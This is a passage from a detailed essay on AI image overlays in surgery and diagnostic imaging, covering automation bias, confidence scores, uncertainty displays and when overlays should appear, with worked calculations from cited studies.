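The difference among qualified surgeons wasn't statistically significant. The paper suggests that the overlay may have disrupted their usual way of searching, but calls this explanation speculative. It would fit the hidden-finding experiments, in which marks on the picture drew attention away from other things. The overlay didn't lead surgeons to report more injuries that hadn't happened, but the paper cautions that this doesn't prove the overlay is safe, because in a real operation a cautious surgeon would stop and check.

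### Coloured nerves on ultrasound

For a nerve block, an anaesthetist uses ultrasound to guide a needle close to a nerve, then injects local anaesthetic around it. *Evaluation of the impact of assistive artificial intelligence on ultrasound scanning* tested an AI aid with 21 anaesthetists who weren't experts in the technique. They scanned for six blocks, half with the AI and half without, while experts judged the results. The anaesthetists found the correct view in 56 of 62 scans with the AI and 47 of 62 without it. They correctly identified 188 of 212 structures (89%) with the AI and 161 of 208 (77%) without it.

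This is a real improvement on a live task, but an average of 89% is compatible with very different behaviour when the AI is wrong. *Assistive artificial intelligence for ultrasound image interpretation in regional anaesthesia* gives an idea of how often that happens. Experts reviewed videos with colours added by ScanNav, a commercial system, and judged that it had identified the structure correctly in 93.5% of cases. It missed the structure in 3.0% and marked something wrongly in 3.5%. Suppose the AI in the live experiment was also right 93.5% of the time:

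- If wrong colouring misled the anaesthetists every time (w = 0), they must have been correct in 94.8% of the cases where the AI was right.
- If wrong colouring never affected them (w = 77.4%, their unaided accuracy), they must have been correct in 89.5% of the cases where it was right.

When the AI is rarely wrong, the average result hardly changes even if operators follow every one of its errors. Randomised trials of polyp detection in colonoscopy have the same limitation because they report overall detection rates. To measure how often operators follow wrong overlays (w), researchers have to record the AI's output for every scan and analyse its errors separately, or introduce errors on purpose.

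The 93.5% is probably too high for this purpose. Experts acquired those videos from volunteers, and non-experts would give the AI poorer pictures. The reviewers also judged colours already on the screen, which may be a more lenient test than drawing the structures themselves. In *Variability between human experts and artificial intelligence in identification of anatomical structures*, 19 experts drew structures, and their average agreement with one another was a Dice score of 0.88 for arteries but only 0.48 for nerves. Their average agreement with the AI was 0.86 and 0.41. For the radial nerve in the arm, the experts agreed less with one another (0.21) than with the AI (0.27).

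It is hard to say how often anaesthetists should reject an overlay that colours a nerve if experts can't agree on where the nerve is. Some of the disagreement may be about edges, as with the sella, and a small shift greatly lowers the Dice score for a small structure. But an operator who sees no clear reason in the underlying grey image to reject the overlay hasn't necessarily verified it, because the image may be too ambiguous to reveal an error.

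Deliberately adding errors to overlays would partly show how often operators follow wrong ones, but according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, nobody has yet tried this with sonographers during live scanning. Researchers could do it safely by having operators scan volunteers without a needle. In a small share of scans, they would shift the colour marking the nerve onto a neighbouring tendon, then ask the operator to point to the nerve.

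### Advice embedded in the scene

Outside medicine, one experiment has compared how people treat right and wrong AI advice when it appears in the scene itself and when it appears on a map. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026), 32 people wearing Apple Vision Pro headsets had 20 seconds to choose one of four coffee machines in a two-floor building. The best machine had the shortest combined walking and queueing time. The "X-ray" display showed the machines and queues through the walls, at full size and in their true positions. The other display showed a flat map in the headset.

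A simulated AI highlighted one machine in half of the trials. In each block of eight such trials, it picked the best machine five times, a mediocre one twice and the worst one once. Liu and colleagues describe this as 75% accuracy because they gave half a point for a mediocre choice, but the AI picked the best machine only 62.5% of the time.

The researchers had expected the X-ray display to help people judge the advice, since nobody would have to translate a map into the building around them, but it made them worse at this. Participants followed poor suggestions 1.41 times per block with the X-ray display and 0.72 times with the map. Compared with having no AI, their median score with the X-ray display was 0.20 higher when the AI was right and 0.16 lower when it was wrong. With the map, neither change was statistically significant.

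The interviews help explain this. With the map, 22 of the 32 participants usually made their own choice before consulting the AI. With the X-ray display, participants often started from the AI's suggestion. Some found the queues hard to count because the figures overlapped, and a machine just behind a wall looked close even when the route to it was long. Several said that the X-ray display's realism made the AI's suggestion more convincing. Their confidence was about the same with both displays, so they were unaware of doing worse with the X-ray display.

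Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem was mainly over-reliance, but a simpler explanation is that the X-ray display made the task harder. Even without AI, the median score was 0.66 with the X-ray display and 0.88 with the map. With AI, participants wrongly followed and wrongly rejected its advice roughly twice as often with the X-ray display as with the map. They rejected the AI in favour of a worse option 1.63 times per block with the X-ray display and 0.84 times with the map. Over-reliance stands out only when participants are compared with someone choosing at random.

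Relying on the AI was quite reasonable when participants used the harder X-ray display. They scored 0.20 higher when the AI was right and 0.16 lower when it was wrong, so it had to be right in about 44% of trials (0.16 / (0.16 + 0.20)) for them to break even. It was right in 62.5%. This estimate is rough because the scores are medians and include half points. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 0.75, compared with the 0.70 that participants achieved with the X-ray display and AI together. With the map, participants scored 0.88 without the AI, so copying every suggestion would have lowered their scores.

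These findings may apply only partly to surgery. The participants were 18 to 28 years old, some found the display unfamiliar, and the worst result of a wrong answer was a slow coffee. They were also judging distances and queues, which have little in common with recognising tissue. The closest surgical equivalent is a drawing of a vessel deep inside the liver, where the surgeon can't see it directly and its depth is hard to judge. An outline around visible bone is a much weaker parallel, because placing it on the bone makes the two easier to compare. The importance of being able to check the advice probably does apply to surgery. If putting the advice on the scene makes the evidence harder to read, people will depend more on the advice, and a realistic display won't necessarily make them aware of this.

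### Why senior clinicians are harder to mislead

Experienced clinicians might resist wrong overlays because they see the error, or because they take less notice of overlays in general. In the second case, they also get less help from correct overlays.

The mammography figures can't tell these explanations apart, and a little algebra shows why. Imagine readers who adopt the AI's answer in a fixed share f of cases, with no ability to tell whether it is right, and give their own answer in the rest:

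r = f + (1 − f)·a

w = (1 − f)·a

r − w = f

The gap between r and w is then the share of cases in which readers follow the AI, which would be about 60% for the inexperienced readers in Dratsch's experiment and about 37% for the very experienced ones. The second equation then gives their unaided accuracy, about 49% and 72% respectively. Both pairs of numbers are plausible. The very experienced readers could have produced these results by being better at reading mammograms and following the AI less often, without ever recognising that a suggestion was wrong.

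Readers like these break even at p = a, so they gain from the AI only if it is more accurate than they are. This also casts doubt on the 84% calculated earlier for inexperienced readers, because someone with an unaided accuracy of 70% who followed suggestions blindly would break even at 70%. A break-even point of 84% would mean that wrong suggestions were more persuasive than right ones. It seems more likely that the inexperienced readers' unaided accuracy was below 70%.

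*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers assessed scans of blood vessels in the brain with and without AI marks. In cases where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the mark and 23.3% with it. Among moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. Among very experienced readers, it was 63.3% both times.

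Without the marks, the very experienced readers did no better on these scans than the beginners, so a better first reading can't explain their resistance. They may have been better at judging a spot once the AI had marked it, which would be a skill at catching errors, or they may have ignored the marks. Each group gave only 30 ratings, so the identical percentages may be partly due to chance.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with radiology residents in which wrong AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant cases. Advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, chose the correct next step for 88% of malignant cases when the AI was right and 96% when it was wrong. The difference is probably chance, but there is no sign that right advice helped them, although they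 had room to improve. That looks more like disuse of the AI than skilled checking of its output. The results also suggest that the relevant experience is fairly specific, since both groups were still in training but the advanced residents had spent time on this kind of image.

Expertise doesn't always stop clinicians from following a wrong overlay. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* examined decisions about Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners sometimes changed their decision to match a wrong AI prediction, and the paper found no statistically significant difference in this between experts and non-experts. In these cases, examiners were less confident and the AI's assessments were often unstable. If the AI fails mostly on ambiguous images, even an expert may not know enough to spot the error. The paper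 suggests testing whether showing examiners the AI's confidence would help.

In the 2024 pituitary study, experts changed 14 of 36 outlines and students changed 25 of 36. If experts had been better at picking out the AI's good suggestions, a larger share of their changes should have been improvements. Instead, the share was smaller: experts' scores improved on 13 images and worsened on 6, while students' scores improved on 24 and worsened on 8. The numbers are small, experts had less room to improve, and the scoring may have penalised them for reasonable disagreement. Still, the results don't support the idea that experts used the overlay more selectively. Khan and colleagues suggest that experts may have trusted it less, or may have been too accurate at the start to gain much.

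The evidence fits clinicians using the AI less at least as well as it fits them detecting its errors better, though none of these experiments tested the question cleanly. A clean test would need a record of the clinician's first judgement, the AI's output and the final decision in each case, which *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping. When the AI disagrees with the first judgement, a clinician who detects errors will accept most of its correct output and reject most of its wrong output, while one who barely uses it will reject both. In a simulated pituitary operation, the surgeon could point to the edge of the sella before pressing the foot pedal and again a few seconds after the outline appears.

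## Showing how confident the AI is

Operators might reject more wrong outlines if the display marked the doubtful ones. To help with this, the London pituitary system lets the surgeon press a second foot pedal to add a label such as "Sella: 92%" beside the outline. The surgeon can switch the number off without losing the outline. Khan and colleagues describe the number as an indication of the model's confidence, not a direct measure of accuracy. But during an operation, a surgeon could easily read "92%" as the share of the outline that is correct, or as the chance that the bone inside it is safe to open.

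### How the London score works

The software averages the network's probabilities over the pixels it has labelled as sella. It makes a separate calculation for the carotids. Suppose it has labelled 1,000 pixels as sella, of which 900 have a probability of 0.98 and 100 near the edge have a probability of 0.60:

(900 × 0.98 + 100 × 0.60) / 1,000 = 0.942

The display would show an average of 94%, although the probability is only 60% at the edge, where the surgeon has to decide how far to open the bone. The average is much higher because only a tenth of the pixels it covers are at the edge.

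The score also doesn't show where the doubtful pixels are. If the sella is a circle 12 mm across, those 100 pixels could form a rim 0.3 mm wide around its edge, which is less than the disagreement between consultants. The display would also read 94% if they formed a single patch nearly 4 mm across on the side next to the carotid.

If the software labels a pixel only when its probability is at least 0.5, the confidence score can't fall below 50%, because every pixel in the average meets that minimum. A score of 60% would then be near the bottom of the range, though a surgeon might read it as "better than even". Raising the threshold to 0.7 would remove the 100 edge pixels in the example and raise the score to 98%, even though the network's output would be unchanged and the outline would cover less of the sella.

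The score's most serious omission is tissue that the network has missed, because the software averages probabilities only over the pixels the network marks. The London network missed 86% of the carotid pixels in its test images. If the pixels it did mark had an average probability of 0.80, the display would read "Carotid: 80%" while most of the artery had no outline. If the network marked no carotid, the software would have nothing to average, so the surgeon would get no number when a warning mattered most.

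At best, the score is an estimate of precision. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the pixels with a probability of 0.8 really are the structure. With well-calibrated probabilities, about 942 of the 1,000 pixels in the example would be sella, a precision of 94%. Software could also estimate recall by adding up the probabilities outside the outline. If another 400 pixels had a probability of 0.40 each, about 160 of them would be sella, and the estimated recall would be 942 / (942 + 160), or about 85%. This estimate could warn surgeons about an incomplete carotid outline, but only if the network gave the missed artery a substantial probability. If it gave those pixels a probability of 0.01, the estimated recall would be too high. Developers need to compare both estimates with experts' outlines before anyone relies on them.

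The London software recalculates the score for every frame and smooths the result over time, because a number that changed 24 times a second would be unreadable. Smoothing also makes the display slower to react. Suppose the software calculates each displayed value by giving the newest frame's score a weight of 10% and the previous displayed value a weight of 90%. If an instrument enters the view and the unsmoothed score drops at once from 94% to 60%, the display would still show 70% half a second later and 63% after a full second. The outline could already have bent around the tool while the displayed score was still falling.

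A display can also show uncertainty on the image itself, at the places where it applies. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Image-Guided Surgery* (2025) describes two ways to do this with a contour. One changes the thickness or colour of the line where its position is uncertain, and the other draws a range of possible lines. In the example, software could draw one line around the pixels with a probability above 0.9 and another around those above 0.5. The lines would nearly touch where the edge was clear and separate by up to 4 mm where it was uncertain. The surgeon would know which side needed checking, but would have a second line across the tissue. As with an error margin, neither line would help if the network had outlined the wrong structure.

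### Ambiguous or unfamiliar

A network can be unreliable for two reasons. The image may be ambiguous, as when the sella merges into the surrounding bone without a visible edge. Experts also disagree about such images, and more training images may not help much. Or the image may be unlike anything in the training data, such as anatomy scarred by two earlier operations. Training on more examples like it could help, but until then the network's probabilities may be high or low regardless of whether it is right.

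*Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* points out that a score like the London one reflects ambiguity, not unfamiliarity. The network's parameters are fixed while it runs, so it produces only one set of probabilities for each frame, and there is no second set to compare it with.

One way to detect unfamiliar images is to train several networks separately and compare their predictions. Training pushes the predictions closer together on familiar images, but they can differ more on unfamiliar ones. If five networks all give a pixel a 0.5 probability of being sella, their predictions match and indicate that the pixel is ambiguous. If three give 0.8 and two give 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but the disagreement suggests that the image is unfamiliar. Another method runs the same frame through one network several times, randomly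 switching off different parts of the network each time, and compares the predictions.

Both methods need several passes per frame, which multiplies the computation. Five passes through a network as fast as ConsisTNet, at about 5 milliseconds each, would take 25 milliseconds and fit into the 42 milliseconds between frames. Five passes through a network that took 20 milliseconds would take 100 milliseconds and fall behind the video, unless the hospital bought enough hardware to run them in parallel. Speed matters less for images that clinicians review later. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes using an ensemble of models as a second opinion on a radiology AI that is already in use. However, networks trained on the same labels can make the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't prove they are right.

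Hasan, Shahriar and colleagues (2026), in *PolypSAM-Open*, tested a method for colonoscopy that needs less computation. Their model outlines polyps and reduces each image to 64 numbers, which act as coordinates. Training moves polyp images towards a common centre and random noise away from it. A new image's distance from that centre then measures how unfamiliar it is to the model. This needs only one pass and adds about 3 milliseconds, so detecting unfamiliar images doesn't always multiply the computing time. But the whole model took 166 milliseconds per image, about four frames at the London system's rate, which is too slow for an overlay on live video.

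The test used 120 images of polyps and 590 of instruments such as snares and forceps, which the model had never seen. Hasan and colleagues measured success with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen instrument gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen polyp. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. PolypSAM-Open scored 0.9535. A comparison model, fine-tuned on polyps in the standard way, scored 0.4263, so it ranked instruments as more familiar than polyps slightly more often than the reverse. This doesn't show that standard fine-tuning makes instruments look like polyps to a network. Hasan and colleagues appear to have used the distance measure for both models, although only PolypSAM-Open was trained for it, so a result near chance is not surprising for the comparison model.

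A second comparison is more relevant to the London score. Hasan and colleagues tested three common measures that use the probabilities behind PolypSAM-Open's outlines. The simplest, which uses the model's highest probability, had an AUROC of 0.5074, and the other two reached 0.5234 and 0.6785. Instruments have sharp edges, so the model outlined them with high probability even though they weren't polyps. The test made this more likely by giving the model a box around each instrument, in effect instructing it to outline whatever was inside. The London network gets no such box, so its score may do better, but a high score is still weak evidence that a scene is familiar.

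Even a good unfamiliarity score can produce many false warnings. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of polyp images, PolypSAM-Open flagged 79% of instrument images. Nearly all the flags in the test were correct, but only because instrument images outnumbered polyp images by almost five to one. If 50 of every 1,000 images showed instruments and the rest showed polyps, the model would flag about 40 instrument images and about 48 polyp images, so more than half the warnings would be false. Hasan and colleagues did not test blood, smoke, blur or residual stool, and no endoscopists used the system.

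### What surgeons wanted to see

The UCL group's 2026 interpretability study surveyed 47 neurosurgeons on what they would like to see with an outline. Each surgeon looked at the same still frame with five different additions, in random order, and rated each addition on five questions. They then ranked the five additions and the plain outline.

| Addition | What it displays | Mean rating (out of 5) | Ranked above the plain outline? |
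|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | Colours for the model's certainty across each structure | 4.18 | Yes |
| Certainty score | One percentage for each structure | 4.08 | Yes |
| Similarity score | A percentage for how closely the scene matches the training images | 3.80 | Yes |
| Nearest neighbours | The two training images most like the current scene | 3.68 | No clear difference |
| Saliency map | Colours for the regions that mattered most to the model's output | 3.62 | No clear difference |

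The surgeons ranked the certainty map and the certainty score significantly above the other three, with no significant difference between the two. They liked the map because it showed which boundaries needed more attention, and the score because they could read it quickly.

They also had practical objections. One asked whether "75% certain" was "good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid". Answering that requires a tested threshold, which should depend on the structure and on what the surgeon is about to do. Another expected the other numbers on the screen to influence their judgment, so that 80% might seem fine beside scores in the 60s but unacceptable beside scores in the 90s. This anchoring effect would be a particular problem in pituitary surgery, where 80% scores for the sella and the carotid could come from outlines of very different quality.

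Some surgeons thought the certainty map was cluttered and obstructed their view. Others disliked having to look away from the anatomy to read the percentages, which the mock-up placed in a separate legend. The London system puts the number next to the structure's name, which should help. Overall, the surgeons thought numbers were more practical during an operation and maps more useful for teaching afterwards, and several wanted to be able to switch between them. *AISIM* evaluated interface elements for an ultrasound aid. Six responses to its question about improvements said the tool had enough functions and that more would add to doctors' workload. One asked the developers to remove the AI's top three suggestions because they made doctors hesitate.

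Saliency maps drew complaints because they show a surgeon which region influenced the network but not whether its answer is reliable. One participant also noticed that the map focused more on the most obvious boundaries than on the transitional areas, which are the most dangerous during surgery. Nearest-neighbour explanations would put three pictures in front of a surgeon who is trying to watch one, and a small difference between two similar-looking patients can matter a great deal. An explanation may also help with only some kinds of error. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied stored cancer scans and found that one type of explanation helped readers check individual lesions but not the AI's logic for classifying them.

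The study suggests that similarity displays may be partly redundant, because some certainty estimates can also reveal unfamiliar scenes. Hasan and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt this for scores like London's, which come from the outline's own probabilities. The surgeons may therefore have ranked similarity low more because the mock-up showed it as a single unexplained percentage for the whole scene than because the information has little value.

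All five displays were mock-ups that the researchers drew in PowerPoint and an image editor, using invented but plausible values. They explained to the surgeons what each display was supposed to do. The surgeons gave the certainty map 4.32 out of 5 for showing how accurate the AI's prediction was, although no model had calculated the values it showed. The ratings therefore measure how convincing the surgeons found the idea. A real certainty map could flicker, lag behind the live image or be wrong, and one still image would not show these problems.

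### Effects on trust and performance

*Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery*, a 2026 preprint from the same group, tested working designs on video. It randomly assigned 70 clinicians with experience of pituitary surgery to a basic or an enhanced version of the AI, and 64 finished. Both versions outlined the sella. The enhanced version also included an explanation of the model, information about earlier publications, and labels showing how reliable each outline was. Participants outlined the sella in six clips, first alone and then with the option of using the AI, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 each time. The AI's performance declined with each clip except the last.

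| Clip | Median trust, basic version | Median trust, enhanced version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI performance | 5.00 | 5.00 | .521 |
| Worst AI performance | 3.67 | 3.00 | .035 |
| Final clip | 4.33 | 3.67 | .019 |

Trust fell with both versions as the AI got worse. The drop from the best clip to the worst was 2.00 points with the enhanced version and 1.33 with the basic one, so participants could judge much of the decline without labels. This makes sense because they could see the sella for themselves. The labels might matter more for a structure that is harder to see, although the AI's confidence might also be less reliable there.

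The final clip is harder to interpret. It broke the declining order, so the AI must have done better on it than on the previous clip. Median trust rose by about two-thirds of a point in both groups, but the enhanced group still trusted the AI less. That was sensible caution if the last outline was mediocre, but if it was good, the enhanced version had left participants too suspicious after a bad experience. The results could also be due to chance, since neither of the two lower p-values is below .017, the threshold under a strict correction for three comparisons.

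The enhanced group received the explanation and the labels together, so the effect can't be attributed to either one alone. The equal trust on the best clip suggests that the additions didn't simply make people more sceptical of AI. This suggests the labels were responsible, since they could change from clip to clip. But the earlier publications might have raised trust in general while the explanation of the model's weaknesses lowered it for bad outlines. Adding one group with only the explanation and another with only the labels would separate the effects.

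Participants drew the sella more accurately with the AI, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions on either the best or the worst clip. On the best clip, senior clinicians had a median Dice score of 0.95 with the enhanced version and 0.90 with the basic one (p = .066). When the AI was inaccurate, the middle half of scores spanned 0.07 in the enhanced group and 0.21 in the basic group (p = .004). This greater consistency would be valuable if it came from fewer dangerous drawings, but scores can also move closer together because the best drawings get worse or because everyone copies the same bad outline. The lower trust makes widespread copying less likely but does not rule it out.

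*Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*, another 2026 preprint from the group, reports a test of its system in simulated operations. Fifteen trainees and four experts removed a tumour from a realistic model with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart and in random order. The team had refined the foot-pedal control and the confidence display after an earlier round of testing. The surgeons' average score on OSATS, a standard rating of technical skill, was 19.79 with the AI and 17.32 without it (p = 0.027).

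Trainees improved from 16.60 to 19.20, a gain of 2.6 points. For the overall averages to be correct, the four experts must have improved from about 20.0 to 22.0, a gain of 2.0 points. These gains are too similar to support the preprint's claim that the trainees accounted for the improvement while the experts' performance remained stable. Four people are too few to show whether experts benefit less than trainees, or at all.

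The simulation compared the whole system with no AI, so it can't show whether the confidence score contributed to the improvement. The surgeons' workload rating also rose, from 22.26 to 26.42 (p = 0.014). Reading the score may have contributed to this increase, but so may operating the pedals or comparing the outline with the bone. Isolating the score's effect would require surgeons to use the same outline with and without the score.

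In other tasks, displays of uncertainty have had mixed results. In *Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation* (Maruccio, Simões and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians corrected outlines of the area to treat with radiotherapy in ten patients. They spent about as long and changed about as much with simulated uncertainty maps as without them. They had little trust in the maps and used them mainly to confirm decisions. However, the outlines were already good, so they contained few serious errors for the maps to reveal.

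Acherki, Nigay and colleagues found a larger benefit in *Visualization of Tracking Uncertainty in AR-based Surgical Guidance* (2026). They tested displays of the possible error in a tracked instrument's position during a surgical drilling task, first with 24 non-professionals and then with four surgeons. Showing the uncertainty improved drilling accuracy by 24% but lengthened the task by 76%. People can respond to a margin of error in position by lining up the drill more carefully, whereas a label such as "Sella: 80%" gives no distance or direction, so the surgeon has to work out what to do about it.

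### When distrust helps

A confidence label can make surgery safer by reducing surgeons' trust in bad overlays, but only if it shows low confidence when the overlay is wrong, the surgeon acts on it, and whatever the surgeon does instead works better. A label that shows low confidence too often can also lead surgeons to reject good overlays.

The earlier break-even formula can be extended to show this. As before, p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, and r and w are the operators' success rates when they use right and wrong overlays. Suppose they ignore the overlay whenever its label is low. Their success rate is then g in cases where the AI was right and b in cases where it was wrong. If s is the share of wrong overlays with a low label and f is the share of right overlays with one:

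change in accuracy = (1 − p)·s·(b − w) − p·f·(r − g)

The first part is the gain from ignoring wrong overlays, and the second is the loss from ignoring correct ones. The table uses invented figures, with p = 90%, r = 95%, w = 30% and g = 85%.

| Situation | s | f | b | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good labels | 80% | 10% | 60% | +1.5 points |
| Poor labels | 50% | 30% | 60% | −1.2 points |
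| Good labels, but operators do no better alone | 80% | 10% | 30% | −0.9 points |

The last row could apply whenever blood or unusual anatomy makes the view hard for both the network and the surgeon. Surgeons who reject the outline then have to rely on their own judgement, which is no more accurate. But if a low-confidence label prompts them to use a Doppler probe, and the probe raises their success rate to 95% whether or not the AI was right, good labels would improve accuracy by 5.2 points. Some of the 47 surgeons suggested this use, saying a certainty map could show them where they needed other equipment. The trust experiment could not measure that benefit because its participants had only a video clip.

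A high confidence label on a wrong overlay is more dangerous, because it gives the surgeon a reason to skip those checks. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a similar danger with written advice. Physicians whose own answer was wrong accepted correct AI advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation, compared with 34% without one. But physicians whose own answer was right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 92% without one. Since acceptance rose by 43 points for correct advice and 57 points for wrong advice, citations would improve accuracy overall only if the AI was right in more than about 57% of its disagreements with physicians. The questions with and without citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the entire change. Strong and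 colleagues reviewed 11 healthcare studies for how well trust matched the AI's competence. Three of these linked reliance to over-reliance or related biases, particularly when explanations seemed highly reassuring or time was short.

Developers could hide doubtful overlays altogether, so that clinicians don't have to interpret a low confidence label. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians making treatment decisions about acute respiratory failure. With inaccurate AI advice, 50% of their decisions were correct, significantly worse than without AI. When the AI withheld its uncertain output, 55% were correct, so hiding bad advice recovered only part of the loss. Clinicians also became more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated. This increase appeared only among clinicians who had not used AI in practice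 before.

Hiding a doubtful carotid outline could cause a similar error if surgeons took the blank area to be safe. If developers hide low-confidence outlines, they should replace them with a warning such as "carotid position uncertain", so that surgeons know to look for the artery another way.

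## When the overlay appears, who controls it and how it is checked

A warning such as "carotid position uncertain" helps only if it is on the screen when the surgeon needs it. But the London system shows no overlay until someone presses the foot pedal, so a surgeon who felt sure of the anatomy might never see the warning.

### What makes the overlay appear

An overlay can stay on the screen throughout a procedure, appear when the operator asks for it, or appear when software detects something, such as an instrument close to an artery. The entries in the table are inferences from how each trigger works, not trial results.

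| Trigger | Cost in attention | What it misses | Who decides that help is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | Marks compete with the tissue for the whole procedure | Only what the network fails to mark | Nobody, since the overlay is there whether or not it helps |
| On request | A pedal press and a look, at moments the operator chooses | Any problem the operator doesn't suspect | The operator |
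| Instrument position or detected risk | An interruption at every alarm, true or false | Any danger the software fails to detect | The software, using a rule its developers set |

Endoscopists looking for polyps need an overlay that appears without a request, because someone who has overlooked a polyp has no reason to ask about it. But if the overlay stays on, the operator has to work around it during long stretches when it isn't useful. In some of the hidden-finding experiments, people with overlays often missed a screw or a clip, and there are more opportunities for such misses when an overlay is on for 90 minutes than for two minutes.

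The London team chose to show the overlay on request, which the 38 neurosurgeons who ranked designs also preferred. Making people ask for the AI's advice is one form of "cognitive forcing", the use of designs that push people to think before they accept an answer. Another is deliberately slowing the program to give people time to reach their own answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports that such designs improved performance and reduced reliance on AI in earlier studies, but people took longer to decide.

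An overlay that appears only on request can't warn an operator who doesn't know there is a problem. A surgeon who has mistaken the bile duct for a duct that is safe to cut may feel as confident as one who has identified it correctly. Suppose surgeons are about to make a serious mistake in 20 of every 1,000 operations, feel doubtful in 8 of those 20, and request the overlay only when in doubt. Even a perfect overlay could then prevent at most 8 of the 20 mistakes.

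Hospitals could avoid this by having surgeons press the pedal to request the overlay before every opening of the bone, whether or not they have doubts. The London surgeons used the overlay at similar fixed points, just before they opened the bone and then the dura, the membrane beneath it. But a routine covers only the steps listed in advance, and a surgeon can also go wrong between them.

Software that detects danger could warn a surgeon who suspects nothing, but it has to do so early enough for the surgeon to stop. Suppose the tip of an instrument moves at 10 mm a second. The software takes 0.1 seconds to draw the outline and waits another 0.5 seconds to make sure the danger isn't a flicker, and the surgeon needs 0.5 seconds to react:

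10 mm/s × (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5) s = 11 mm

The alarm would therefore have to sound 11 mm from the artery. If the sella is 12 mm across with an artery close to each side, the instrument would be within 11 mm of an artery almost everywhere there, so the overlay would almost always be on. If the instrument moves at 2 mm a second, the distance falls to 2.2 mm, which is more practical. Instrument triggers therefore suit slow movements better than quick ones, at least in a space this narrow.

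An alarm that depends on the carotid outline would fail whenever the network missed the artery. Instruments distort the outlines, so the overlay would tend to appear just when a tool had made it less reliable. A single camera image doesn't directly measure depth, so a tool held well above the bone could set off an alarm because it appeared to overlap the artery on screen.

If the software checks for danger once a second and is wrong in 1% of checks, a surgeon who never goes near the artery would still get about six false alarms in ten minutes. Surgeons might then learn to override the alarms, as clinicians do with drug-safety alerts. In a 2026 scoping review, Mevik and colleagues describe a notable gap in the prospective use of surgical AI that uses real-time data to prompt the team to act before a complication occurs.

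Surgeons seem to want warnings as well as control. In *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026) showed 53 surgeons from five continents footage of robotic operations on the upper digestive tract and asked how useful five kinds of AI help would be. Recognising anatomy scored highest (4.57), followed by detecting risks (4.45), help from a vision-language model (3.94), guidance on decisions (3.51) and recognising the current surgical step (3.36).

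These wishes are hard to reconcile with the neurosurgeons' preference for activating the overlay themselves, because a risk detector that works only when the surgeon presses a pedal would defeat its purpose. One compromise would be to show anatomy on request and give automatic warnings only for a few serious dangers. The ratings are weak evidence of how either would work in practice, though, because 79.2% of the 53 surgeons had never used such tools while operating. About three-quarters said they would feel confident relying on AI tools that had passed clinical validation.

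A study of a system already in use found less enthusiasm. Thornton, Cher and colleagues interviewed 30 surgeons and 17 people who had led the introduction of the Operating Room Black Box at three academic centres. The product records and analyses operations for later review but doesn't draw overlays. *Gaps Between Surgeon Expectations and Real-World Effects of Intraoperative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Maikhuri, 2026) reports that 57% of the surgeons were neutral about it, 37% favourable and 7% negative. The interviewees said the AI needed considerable extra training before it was usable, case data was slow to obtain, the system had limited ability to predict complications after surgery, and it had led to little academic work.

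The third complaint has little bearing on live warnings, because predicting a complication days later is a different task from noticing a tool near an artery. The need for extra training is more relevant, since a risk detector may not suit a hospital's cameras or techniques. Courtney Balentine, who discussed the study in ConsultantLive's *Bringing AI to the OR*, expects early gains from AI in safety checklists, specimen handling, education and audit. Most of those uses don't require the software to interrupt a surgeon within a second.

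### Judging first or seeing the AI first

An overlay shown only on request lets surgeons form their own view before they see the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues tested how much this order matters with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 findings was present. An AI estimated the probability of each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight gave provisional answers, then saw the output and could change their minds. The researchers compared the answers with those of 10 to 13 other radiologists per image, and favoured images on which those other radiologists had disagreed.

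| Measure | AI from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Radiologist marked a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right (clearer findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong (clearer findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Radiologist called the AI useful (share of images) | 36% | 17% |

The difference in the first row is small but statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.04). Only about 7% of the findings were present, so most answers were an easy "no" and agreement was bound to be high. The order made little difference for findings that need immediate care. Radiologists marked 67% of the critical findings the AI had flagged when they saw its output from the start, and 65% when they judged first. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing their results, so it is weaker evidence, but it suggests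 that people may check more carefully when a mistake would be serious.

The flag influenced radiologists more than the probability behind it can explain. Among those who saw the AI from the start, the share who marked a finding rose from 20% when the AI's probability was just below the cut-off (55–59%) to 48% when it was just above (60–65%). Among those who judged first, the share rose from 25% to 40%. A few percentage points of probability are a poor reason for such a large change in behaviour. An outline on tissue depends on a similar cut-off, so it may persuade surgeons more than the network's probabilities justify.

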